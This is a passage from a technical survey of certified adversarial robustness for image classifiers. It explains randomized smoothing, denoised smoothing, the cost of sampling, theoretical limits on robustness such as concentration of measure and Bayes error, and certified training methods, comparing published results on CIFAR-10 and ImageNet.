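In practice, certifiers set the runner-up's probability pB to its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which shortens the formula to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. With pA = 0.9, it is 0.32. The short formula gives a smaller radius than the full one when many classes share the remaining votes. For example, with the same σ, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.09, but the short one gives none because pA is below one half.

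### Why the answer cannot change within the radius

The proof assumes nothing about the base model except the probabilities of its answers on noisy inputs. Suppose the base model answers "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies of an image, and an attacker then adds a change δ to the image. The noise is now centred on the changed image, so some noisy copies that were rare become common. The smoothed classifier still answers "cat" if the base model does so on more than half of the new copies. Among all base models that fit the 99% figure, the proof considers the one whose share of "cat" answers falls furthest.

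That worst possible model puts its 1% of errors on the noisy copies whose probability rises by the largest factor when the image moves by δ. For Gaussian noise, this factor depends only on how far the copy lies in the direction of δ, so the errors fill the half-space beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. To cut off exactly 1% of the original noise, the boundary has to be 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58 from the image. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards it, 87% of the noisy copies still get the original answer. At 0.58, the image sits on the boundary and the vote is tied. Any other base model with the same pA keeps at least as large a majority, so no change shorter than 0.58 can alter the answer.

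Certifying a larger radius would require more information about the base model, because some models have a decision boundary at exactly the certified radius. For example, smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged, and the formula gives the exact distance to its decision boundary.

Cohen and colleagues also mention a later proof that uses a Lipschitz constant. As the input moves, Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so dividing its value by 1/σ gives the same radius as before. Adding noise and voting thus gives any network a known Lipschitz constant without restricting its layers.

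### Estimating the probability

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and select the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound on pA, using a method that overshoots the true pA with a probability of at most 0.001.
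4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain, which means giving no answer.

The second step needs fresh copies because reusing those from the first would overstate the probability of a class that came first partly by luck. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57. With the same rate of agreement among 1,000 copies, the bound falls to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.49.

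Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is 0.001 to the power 1/n. For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of at most about 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to 1.09.

A larger σ raises the ceiling on the certified radius much faster, but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 samples per image. With σ = 0.25, its baseline system classified 86.6% of test images correctly and certified 57.0% at a radius of 0.5, but none at a radius of 1. With σ = 1, it classified only 48.0% correctly and certified 32.2% at a radius of 0.5, but it certified 19.3% at a radius of 1.

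### What is certain and what is statistical

An error level of 0.001 means that in at most one run in 1,000, the sampled copies are so unrepresentative that the lower bound exceeds the true pA, and the radius may then be too large. Over 10,000 test images, that means at most ten bad certificates on average. The error level is not the fraction of points in the ball that may get a wrong answer. If the lower bound is correct, the theorem covers every point in the ball, including whichever one an attacker would choose. With 100,000 samples at σ = 0.25, tightening the error level to one in a million reduces the largest radius that can be certified only from 0.95 to 0.91.

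A certificate of probabilistic robustness makes a different claim, although it can come from the same samples. Suppose the lower bound on pA is 0.99, σ is 0.25 and the most common class is the correct one. Two statements then follow, each with 99.9% confidence:

- The base model is right on at least 99% of noisy copies. This is probabilistic robustness with a tolerance of 1% and Gaussian noise as the perturbation distribution.
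- The smoothed classifier is right at every point within 0.58 of the image. This is worst-case robustness.

Voting over noisy copies of the input turns the probability into a worst-case radius, so the radius applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the base model. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 nearly always has an ℓ2 length close to 13.9, about 24 times the radius certified when pA is 0.99, so practically none of the noisy copies lie inside the certified ball. A base model could misclassify every point in the ball and still have a pA of 0.99. Certifying the smoothed classifier therefore gives no guarantee when the base model is used alone.

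Voting can remove small pockets of errors like those Szegedy and colleagues described, because the correct answers around a pocket outnumber the errors in it. But it does not remove errors behind a long, flat boundary. For example, the two-input classifier with the margin 10 × (1.8 − a − b), which was wrong in one corner of its square, is linear, so smoothing does not change it. Its certified radius is 1.27, which is the distance to the triangle of errors.

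A smoothed classifier must also estimate the vote when it makes predictions. Cohen and colleagues use fewer samples for this than for certification, and the classifier abstains unless the leading class is clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 samples took 0.15 seconds per image, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. Using 10,000 samples reduced this to 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by moving an image almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the vote may be nearly tied. The classifier will then often abstain, but it will very rarely give a wrong answer.

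### Denoised smoothing

The theorem holds for any base model, but the radius is useful only if the model classifies noisy images correctly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without noise at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed network trained only on clean images classified 8.4% of test images correctly without abstaining, compared with 63.4% for one trained with noise. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% and 56.5%.

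Denoised smoothing makes it possible to use existing classifiers by putting a denoiser in front of them. The denoiser and the classifier together count as the base model, so the theorem applies unchanged. Salman and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with denoisers they had trained for the purpose, and certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced these with diffusion models, image generators whose training consists of removing Gaussian noise from pictures. They process each noisy copy as follows:

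1. Find the step in the diffusion model's noise schedule that matches σ, and rescale the copy to fit it.
2. Run the denoiser once.
3. Give the result to a standard classifier.

A diffusion model normally generates a picture in hundreds of small steps, but the classifiers were more accurate after a single step. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds a little noise and destroys information about the original image, so the denoiser has to make up the missing details. For ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million, without retraining either. They certified 71.1% of images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods, but only 13.1% at a radius of 3, where the best earlier method certified 23.4%.

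Papers published in 2025 improved on this approach. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) found that denoised images drift further from the originals as σ grows, because the denoiser misjudges the noise. It searches for the noise that does the most harm after denoising, much as adversarial training searches for harmful changes, and fine-tunes the classifier on the results. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the denoiser and classifier with one network, trained first to represent the same image in nearly the same way at neighbouring noise levels and then to classify noisy images directly.

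Sun and colleagues choose σ separately for each image. The original theorem assumes the same σ everywhere, but they proved that σ only has to be constant within the certified ball, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. A second smoothed classifier selects σ, and its certified radius is a distance the image can move without changing that selection. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii. Either certificate could be wrong, so their error levels add up, and each gets half of the permitted total of 0.001.

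The table gives certified accuracy in percent at several ℓ2 radii.

| | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 1.0 | ImageNet, 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 61 | 43 | 32 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
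| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 | 57.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest ImageNet figures, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so each figure could be off by about 9 points. Their 3-point lead at a radius of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of progress since 2022. On CIFAR-10, the 2022 results are still the highest in the table at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, and the gains are clearer at larger radii. At a radius of 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 46.6% of 500 images, compared with 35.5% for Carlini and colleagues.

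The last row looks weak partly because it describes a single system, while the other rows use the best of several σ values at each radius. In the same ImageNet tests, ordinary diffusion denoising with σ = 0.5 certified more images at radii 0.5 and 1.0 (64.4% and 52.4%), but none at radius 2.0.

All the ImageNet results at a radius of 1 are well above the 22.4% achieved by Hu and colleagues' largest Lipschitz network, although that network needs no sampling and has no statistical error.

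### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. In 2026, Lin and colleagues measured 9.8 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 123.5 seconds for ImageNet, using standard smoothing with 100,000 samples on newer hardware and a different ImageNet network. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer, certifying one image took 691 seconds even with a compact CIFAR-10 network.

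Diffusion models make every sample slower. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet with 10,000 samples per image. Carlini and colleagues' method took 3 minutes 52 seconds. DensePure, which denoises in several steps and repeats the process to take a majority vote, took up to 52 minutes. Lei and colleagues' single network took 6 seconds and certified 62.6% of images at a radius of 0.5. Their deeper version, shown in the table, took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 samples.

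Another way to save time is to stop sampling once further samples would barely change the radius. In ImageNet tests by Lin and colleagues, a method by Voráček that can stop early took 24.9 seconds per image instead of 123.5. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was nearly the same, at 45.6% against 45.4%.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, replace sampling during use with a second network, the surrogate, which predicts from the clean image how the votes on noisy copies would split. These predictions are sometimes too high, so they calibrate the surrogate by sampling held-out images in the usual way and recording how far each prediction exceeds the sampled lower bound. They then subtract a fixed amount from every prediction, large enough to cover the excess on nearly all of the held-out images. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling, and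 after about 100,000 images the surrogate had saved more computation than its preparation required.

This guarantee is weaker than the one from ordinary sampling, where the error level applies to each input separately, even one that an attacker has chosen. The error level of Park and colleagues is an average over inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images, and an image that an attacker has altered does not come from that distribution. The surrogate is also an ordinary network, without a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so an attacker may be able to change its prediction inside a ball where the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change.

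Lin and colleagues propose a different shortcut, which takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. They approximate the network's response to noise with a linear formula and sample from the resulting distribution of class probabilities instead of running the network, so their confidence bound applies to the approximation, not to pA. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, they report 85.4% accuracy at radius 0, while direct sampling gives 8.4%. Their certified accuracies are not comparable with those in the table.

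### Why the ℓ∞ radius shrinks with dimension

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 balls, which contain only small ℓ∞ balls when the input has many values. A change that moves each of d values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For CIFAR-10, √d is 55.4, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 2.7/255. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66/255, less than one colour step.

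The loss is smaller if the additional values come only from higher resolution, because larger versions of an image stay recognisable under more noise, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Enlarging an image fourfold along each side gives it 16 times as many values. Averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels recovers the small image and reduces the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large. The ℓ2 radius also grows fourfold, which makes up for the fourfold increase in √d.

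At a fixed image resolution, certified accuracy is much lower when an ℓ2 guarantee has to cover an ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, whereas the network that Melis and colleagues trained for verification was certified on 35.8% for the ℓ∞ ball itself.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, with Gaussian noise, no formula that uses only pA and pB can certify a radius larger than R. For any change longer than R, some base model has the same pA and pB but a smoothed answer that changes. The corners of a larger ℓ∞ ball are more than R from the input, so certifying that ball would require more information about the base model or a different type of noise.

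Noise in the shape of the ℓ∞ ball does even worse. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, worked out the exact radius for noise that moves each value by a uniformly random amount between −γ and γ:

ℓ∞ radius = 2γ − 2γ × (1.5 − pA)^(1/d).

The noisy copies of an image fill a cube of width 2γ. If an attacker moves every value by r, the cube moves too, and the old and new cubes share only a fraction (1 − r/2γ)^d of their volume. In the worst case, the base model is wrong everywhere in the part of the new cube that the old one did not cover. Even if pA is 1, certification therefore requires the cubes to share more than half their volume. This allows any r below γ for a single input value, but only r below 0.00045γ for 3,072 values. If γ is half the colour range, the certified ℓ∞ radius for 3,072 values is at most about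 0.06/255.

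## What limits the robustness that any classifier can have?

Certified networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that the best ordinary networks exceed 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best provably robust ones remain below 63%. The gap might exist because no accurate classifier is robust, because the available proofs are too weak, or because training fails to find the right network. The theorems in this section mostly suggest that training is the cause, although none of them establishes this for photographs.

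### Accurate networks with easy proofs exist

Accurate certified networks can exist even when the proof method is interval bounds, the crudest one. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves this for any continuous function f on a compact domain, such as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For any δ > 0, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f on every box of inputs. When the box is a single point, this is the classical universal approximation theorem, which guarantees only that the network's outputs are close to f.

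*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to nearly all common activation functions. Suppose f gives the margin of a classifier that is robust around every image in a finite set, and let m be the lowest margin in the perturbation regions around those images. The theorem gives a network that approximates f with an error δ smaller than m. Its interval bounds are at least m − δ, which is positive, so interval propagation proves it robust on all those images. Because f can itself be a trained network, for every network that a complete verifier could certify, there is another that gives the same answers on those images and that interval propagation can certify.

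The reason is that one function can be written as many different networks, and interval bounds depend on how it is written. Take the ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, the true output lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation bounds the sum between −1 and 2 because it treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. It gives exactly 0 to 1 for the nested version, whose outer ReLU cuts off everything below zero.

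Baader, Mirman and Vechev use this kind of clipping throughout their construction. They cut f into thin horizontal slices and build each slice from bumps, each equal to 1 on one box of a fine grid and falling to 0 just outside it. Clipping keeps the interval error of each slice below the slice's height. In the version by Wang and colleagues, a bump takes 4m + 2 ReLUs for m inputs, or 12,290 for a CIFAR-10 image. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with m, and for a CIFAR-10 image, even a grid that only halves each input's range has 2^3072 boxes, so nobody could build the network.

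A construction that takes much less computation and works for every function is unlikely to exist. Wang and colleagues proved that, for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, finding the output range to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard. (With an error of one half, the answer "0.5" is always good enough.) If a fast method could convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, a single interval pass would give the range, and we could solve 3-SAT problems quickly. Like the hardness of verification, this result concerns the worst cases, so training might still find a suitable network for photographs.

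The existence result also holds when arithmetic is rounded. A computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so a network has to match f at only finitely many points. Hwang and colleagues proved that a floating-point network can reproduce any rounded function exactly, with exact interval bounds on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. Their result holds even without an activation function, because rounding alone makes the layers nonlinear.

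### What interval and linear bounds cannot do

In exact real arithmetic, nearly exact bounds cannot always be made exact. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) showed this in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* with three points on a line. The points −2 and 2 belong to the negative class and 0 to the positive class. A classifier with the score 1 − |x| is robust at all three points for every radius below 1, but there is no ReLU network for which interval propagation can prove robustness at all three points for every such radius.

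A network that classifies correctly all the way up to −1 and 1 must, by continuity, have a score of exactly 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues proved that if a ReLU network takes the same value at two points, its interval bounds on some smaller box strictly between them include that value. Since that value is 0 here, the interval proof of robustness fails at some radius below 1.

The universal theorem still holds for any radius fixed in advance. At a radius of 0.99, the lowest value of the score 1 − |x| is 0.01, so a network with an error below 0.01 is sufficient. A radius of 0.999 needs a different network, and no single network covers every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks, but it takes effect only as the radius approaches half the distance between differently labelled points.

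The result for networks with one hidden layer is stronger. If points are two units apart with alternating labels, and there are at least 2/α + 5 of them, rounded up, then interval propagation cannot certify all of them at radius α for any such network. For a radius of 0.5, that is nine points. For any number of points, some one-hidden-layer network is robust at all of them, but above this threshold interval propagation cannot prove it. Such a network can only add up ReLUs, as in the first version of the ramp, so it has no later layer to clip the accumulated interval errors.

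Both theorems depend on the activation function. Interval arithmetic computes 1 − |x| exactly if the network can use absolute values directly, but Mirman and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such networks were no easier to train or verify.

Linear bounds can be inexact even for simple functions. A ReLU network can compute the larger of x and y as y + ReLU(x − y). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 1, but the straight line above the ReLU gives an upper bound of 0.5x + 0.5y + 0.5, which reaches 1.5. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other ReLU network for this function has exact bounds on every box if the verifier approximates each ReLU separately. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that methods that approximate several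 ReLUs together are also incomplete, however much computation they use, unless the verifier also rewrites the network or, like branch-and-bound verifiers, splits the region.

### Why no useful classifier is robust at every input

If a classifier kept its answer under every change of up to ε, at every possible image, it would give every image the same answer. A photograph of a cat can be turned into a photograph of a lorry in steps no larger than ε. No step could change the classifier's answer, so it would call the lorry a cat. The same argument applies to any two images.

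This argument works on any connected domain, because steps of size ε can link any two of its points. It also works for image files, which hold only whole-number colour values, if ε is at least one colour step. A classifier that uses two classes on such a domain therefore has a decision boundary, and inputs close enough to it cannot be robust.

These failures may do no harm, because an input such as an even blend of a cat and a lorry rarely occurs in practice and has no correct label. Researchers therefore state guarantees for single inputs (this photograph is robust to perturbations up to 8/255) or for a data distribution (36% of images from this source are robust). The share of inputs that a classifier can be robust on depends on how much of the data has to lie near a decision boundary.

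### When almost every input is close to an error

In some high-dimensional spaces, any boundary is close to nearly all inputs, an effect called concentration of measure. For example, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof about classifiers of n-bit strings, where every string is equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the strings, an attacker who can flip a number of bits proportional to √n can raise its error rate to 50%.

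The number of ones in a uniformly random string of n bits averages n/2, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Suppose a classifier errs on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. These strings begin 2.33 standard deviations below the average, or about 1.16√n ones below it. For 10,000 bits, changing at most 116 ones to zeros brings half of all strings into the error set. By the isoperimetric inequality, no other error set of the same size is harder to reach.

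Mahloujifar and colleagues applied this idea more widely in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018). If inputs come from a concentrated distribution and a classifier has even a small error rate, most inputs are close to one it misclassifies. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) describes attacks that find these errors in polynomial time, including in spaces where the parts of each input are independent, unlike neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

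#### A theorem for images

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) covers images more directly, and it does not assume an existing error rate. It makes three assumptions:

- An image is a point in a cube with n dimensions, whose values each run from 0 to 1.
- The images of class c have a probability density on the cube. Its highest value is U, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1.
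- The classifier assigns class c to at most half of the cube's volume.

For ℓ2 changes, these assumptions lead to a simple bound. The share of class c that the classifier gets right, with no error within distance ε, is at most

U × (1 − Φ(√(2π) × ε)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The proof starts from the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes, which has at least half of the volume. By the isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the points within ε of that part fill at least Φ(√(2π) × ε) of the volume. Only the rest of the cube is safe for class c, and it can hold at most U times its own volume in images of that class.

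Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so that U is 2. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, at most 1.2% of the images in the chosen class can be robust. This bound does not depend on n, but the typical distance between two random points grows with √n and is about 22.6 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. A radius of 1 is small by comparison, yet nearly every image in the class is either already misclassified or within that radius of an error.

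The bound is much weaker for ℓ∞ changes. It still holds, because an ℓ∞ ball contains the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, but at a radius of 8/255 it allows up to 94% of the class to be robust. If the classes are separated by whether a single colour value exceeds 0.5, a classifier can reach that figure by checking that value. Shafahi and colleagues also found it harder to prove that ℓ∞ adversarial examples must exist on the cube.

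#### Do photographs meet the assumptions?

The theorem is useful only if U is small, meaning that the images of a class are spread thinly over the cube. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the bound falls below 100% only if U is less than about 9.5, which requires the class to occupy more than a tenth of the cube. Photographs occupy far less than that, because nearly all points in the cube look like random static.

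As a rough estimate, suppose the only regularity in a CIFAR-10 photograph were that its values came in 1,536 neighbouring pairs, each differing by at most 10% of the full range. Only 19% of random pairs are that similar, so such images would fill 0.19^1536 of the cube, and U would be at least 10^1107. The bound would then be vacuous for every radius below about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube. Real photographs break this rule at sharp edges but have many other regularities. The theorem is correct but gives little information about them.

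In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) replaced the density assumption with a smooth generative model, which turns a list of random numbers, the latent code, into an image. Suppose the numbers are independent normal variables and a classifier divides the generated images equally among ten classes. Because the codes are concentrated, at least 88% of them lie within distance 1 of a code whose image is classified differently, however long the list is. If the model never stretches distances by more than a factor L, the images of the two codes are at most L apart.

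In experiments on several datasets, Fawzi and colleagues found their bounds informative about the greatest achievable robustness. However, the bound is loose when L is large, as it must be for a generative model that turns cats into dogs within a short distance in the latent space. The bound also counts every change in the classifier's answer, even when the generated image really has changed from a cat to a dog.

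Bounds of this kind apply to every possible classifier, including human judgement. If people label nearly all images in a set correctly and keep those labels under every perturbation within a radius of 8/255, then a robust classifier exists for those images at that radius, and no valid theorem can rule it out. Concentration may make robustness hard in artificial spaces, but it can't explain why networks fail on changes that people do not notice.

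### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

Even when a robust classifier exists, it may be less accurate on unchanged inputs than a fragile one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution where this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y in, say, 95% of cases and −y in the rest. Each of d weak features is a normal variable with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

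With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has the right sign 99.9% of the time. An accurate classifier therefore relies on the weak features. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average then has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot flip the strong feature, which is 1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

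No classifier can have both advantages. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, while the strong feature usually still shows the true label. The weak and strong features also conflict in 5% of cases without an attack, and in those cases the weak features are correct. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can go against the weak features in at most a fifth of these cases, because each time it does so it makes an error, and a fifth of 5% is 1% of all inputs. Under attack, the features conflict in 95% of cases, and the classifier is right in at most a fifth of them, so its accuracy is at most 19%.

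Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image sets do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest two images with different labels are 54 colour steps apart in ℓ∞ distance, meaning that they differ by that much in at least one value. The usual perturbation radius is 8 steps, so regions of that radius around images of different classes are far from touching. A classifier that compares an image's distances to the nearest training example of each class is correct everywhere within 26 steps of every training image.

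That classifier's score is continuous, so by the theorem of Baader, Mirman and Vechev, there is a network with 100% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set at 8/255, and interval propagation could prove that accuracy. The usual radius is also less than a sixth of the distance between the classes, so the three-point theorem of Mirman and colleagues does not explain why certified accuracy is so low. Yang and colleagues blame training methods, which either do not make the network smooth enough around the data or do not generalise well to new images.

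The distances that Yang and colleagues measured show that accuracy and robustness do not conflict on the images in the dataset, but they do not establish whether the two conflict on new photographs from the same source. Samples from the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues are also far apart, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict on new inputs from that distribution. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker moves each feature by only 0.06. A classifier that memorised the sample would therefore be perfectly robust on it.

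### How uncertain labels limit robust accuracy

Some images have no certain label. If a blurred image shows a cat with probability 70% and a dog with probability 30%, the best answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over the data. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) explains that the Bayes error limits worst-case robustness more than clean accuracy, because a robust classifier must also give neighbouring inputs the same answer.

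For example, inputs could be single numbers, half from class A, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half from class B, spread evenly from 0.9 to 1.9. Between 0.9 and 1 both classes are equally likely, so the best possible clean accuracy is 95%. At a perturbation radius of 0.05, inputs within 0.05 of the decision boundary also fail, so the best possible worst-case accuracy is 90%. If class B began at 1.2 instead, a classifier could reach 100% on both measures.

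The same reasoning works in any number of dimensions. If each input is moved at random within its perturbation region and keeps its label, a classifier that is robust at an input is right on all its moved copies. Its worst-case accuracy therefore cannot exceed the best accuracy any classifier could reach on the moved data. Moving the inputs makes the classes overlap more, which lowers this limit. Zhang and Sun's formula subtracts a further amount for inputs near a boundary. The limit is less strict if the classifier may fail on a small share of each region.

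In an earlier paper, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded Due to Bayes Errors* (2024), the same two researchers estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 at 67.49%. The best certified accuracy they listed, from 2023, was 62.84% at a radius of 2/255. If the estimate is right, certified training has less than five percentage points left to gain at that radius. Progress has been slow, which fits this view. Mirman and colleagues gave the best result in 2021 as 60.5%.

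But the estimate depends on how likely each label is at every point in and around the data, which nobody can observe directly. Zhang and Sun support the idea that labels are uncertain with CIFAR-10H, in which people relabelled CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of the images received uncertain labels. This uncertainty can be slight. If 49 out of 50 people agree on an image, the disagreement adds only 2% to the expected error for that image.

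The clean accuracy of ordinary networks is a stronger reason to doubt the 67.49% estimate. Some networks match more than 99% of CIFAR-10's labels, so uncertain labels on the unchanged images can account for less than one percentage point of lost accuracy. Almost all of the drop to 67.49% must therefore come from classes that begin to overlap when each colour value moves by up to two steps. Images of different classes in the training set are at least 54 steps apart, so the overlap must lie among images that nobody has collected, and its size depends on how the researchers model them. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows that distances within a sample cannot rule out such an overlap. A network with a certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% at this radius would prove the estimate too low.

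## How far apart are certified and attacked accuracy, and why?

RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, listed 73.71% as the highest attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in April 2026. A certified accuracy of 41.78% is among the highest reported for the same region. The two figures come from different networks, so the 32-point gap does not measure the uncertainty about either one. The gap arises partly because networks trained for certification are usually smaller and trained on fewer images, and because making proofs possible lowers their accuracy. Verifiers also fail to prove some true statements, and attacks may miss some errors.

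### Training between two bounds

Ideally, training would minimise the worst-case loss, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification, so developers use a bound instead. Adversarial training minimises a lower bound, the loss at a point that an attack found. Early certified training methods minimised an upper bound, the loss calculated from a verifier's lower bound on the margin.

The two-input network from the earlier verification example, with margin ReLU(s) − 2 × ReLU(d), illustrates both bounds on the worst-case loss. At a radius of 0.1, its lowest margin is 0.1, but interval propagation gives −0.1. The two-class cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), so the worst-case loss is 0.644 and the interval upper bound is 0.744. An attack gives a lower bound, which is 0.644 if it reaches the worst corner but only 0.598 if it stops at a margin of 0.2.

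Training on interval bounds alone makes verification easy but costs accuracy, because the network has to keep its intervals narrow even where its actual outputs are safe. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues list 67.5% clean and 56.0% certified accuracy for this method. They list 78.8% and 64.4% for MTL-IBP, one of several newer methods that combine an attack with interval bounds:

- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, with weight α on the interval loss and 1 − α on the attack loss. With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.694.
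- CC-IBP averages the two margins first and then calculates the loss. With α = 0.5, the average margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693.
- SABR runs an attack, places a smaller box around the point it found, and computes interval bounds for that box only. In the example, a box half as wide in the worst corner has x₁ between 0.5 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.5. The interval bound on the margin is then 0, and the loss is again 0.693.

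These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee robustness. The certificates are still valid because a verifier checks the trained network separately, usually with branch and bound.

The weight on the interval loss, α, can be very small. Melis and colleagues used a similar mixed loss on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, and varied α between 0.05 and 0.0005. Clean and attacked accuracy rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the intervals had too little influence on training.

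### Why loose bounds train better than tight ones

Interval bounds are looser than linear bounds such as CROWN, yet training on them gives better results. De Palma attributes this to interval bounds being smoother and more continuous. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and works best when the loss also changes gradually, but a tight bound can jump after a small change in the weights.

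Suppose the margin is ReLU(d), which is never negative. CROWN bounds ReLU from below with a line, commonly choosing slope 0 if the range of d lies mostly below zero and slope 1 if it lies mostly above. When d runs from −0.201 to 0.199, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0. If a small change in the weights moves that range up by 0.002, the slope becomes 1 and the lower bound falls to −0.199. The interval bound is 0 in both cases.

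Training on intervals also brings a network's interval bounds closer to its true range of outputs, while training without intervals does not, according to a result by Mao and colleagues that Melis and colleagues cite. This fits the theorem that many networks can compute nearly the same function, some with loose interval bounds and some with tight ones. Interval training tends to produce networks with tight bounds, but it can restrict the weights so much that accuracy suffers. De Palma notes that networks trained with tighter bounds can represent more functions, and that researchers have begun to smooth the training loss to make those bounds easier to optimize with gradient descent.

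### One architecture, two kinds of training

De Palma trained the same seven-layer architecture in both ways, so network size can't explain any difference. The teacher network used adversarial training with ten-step PGD. The student used CC-IBP with an extra term that kept the values in its second-to-last layer close to the teacher's, even under attack. De Palma then ran AutoAttack on both networks and gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds for each of the first 500 test images.

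| Radius | Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified (first 500 images) |
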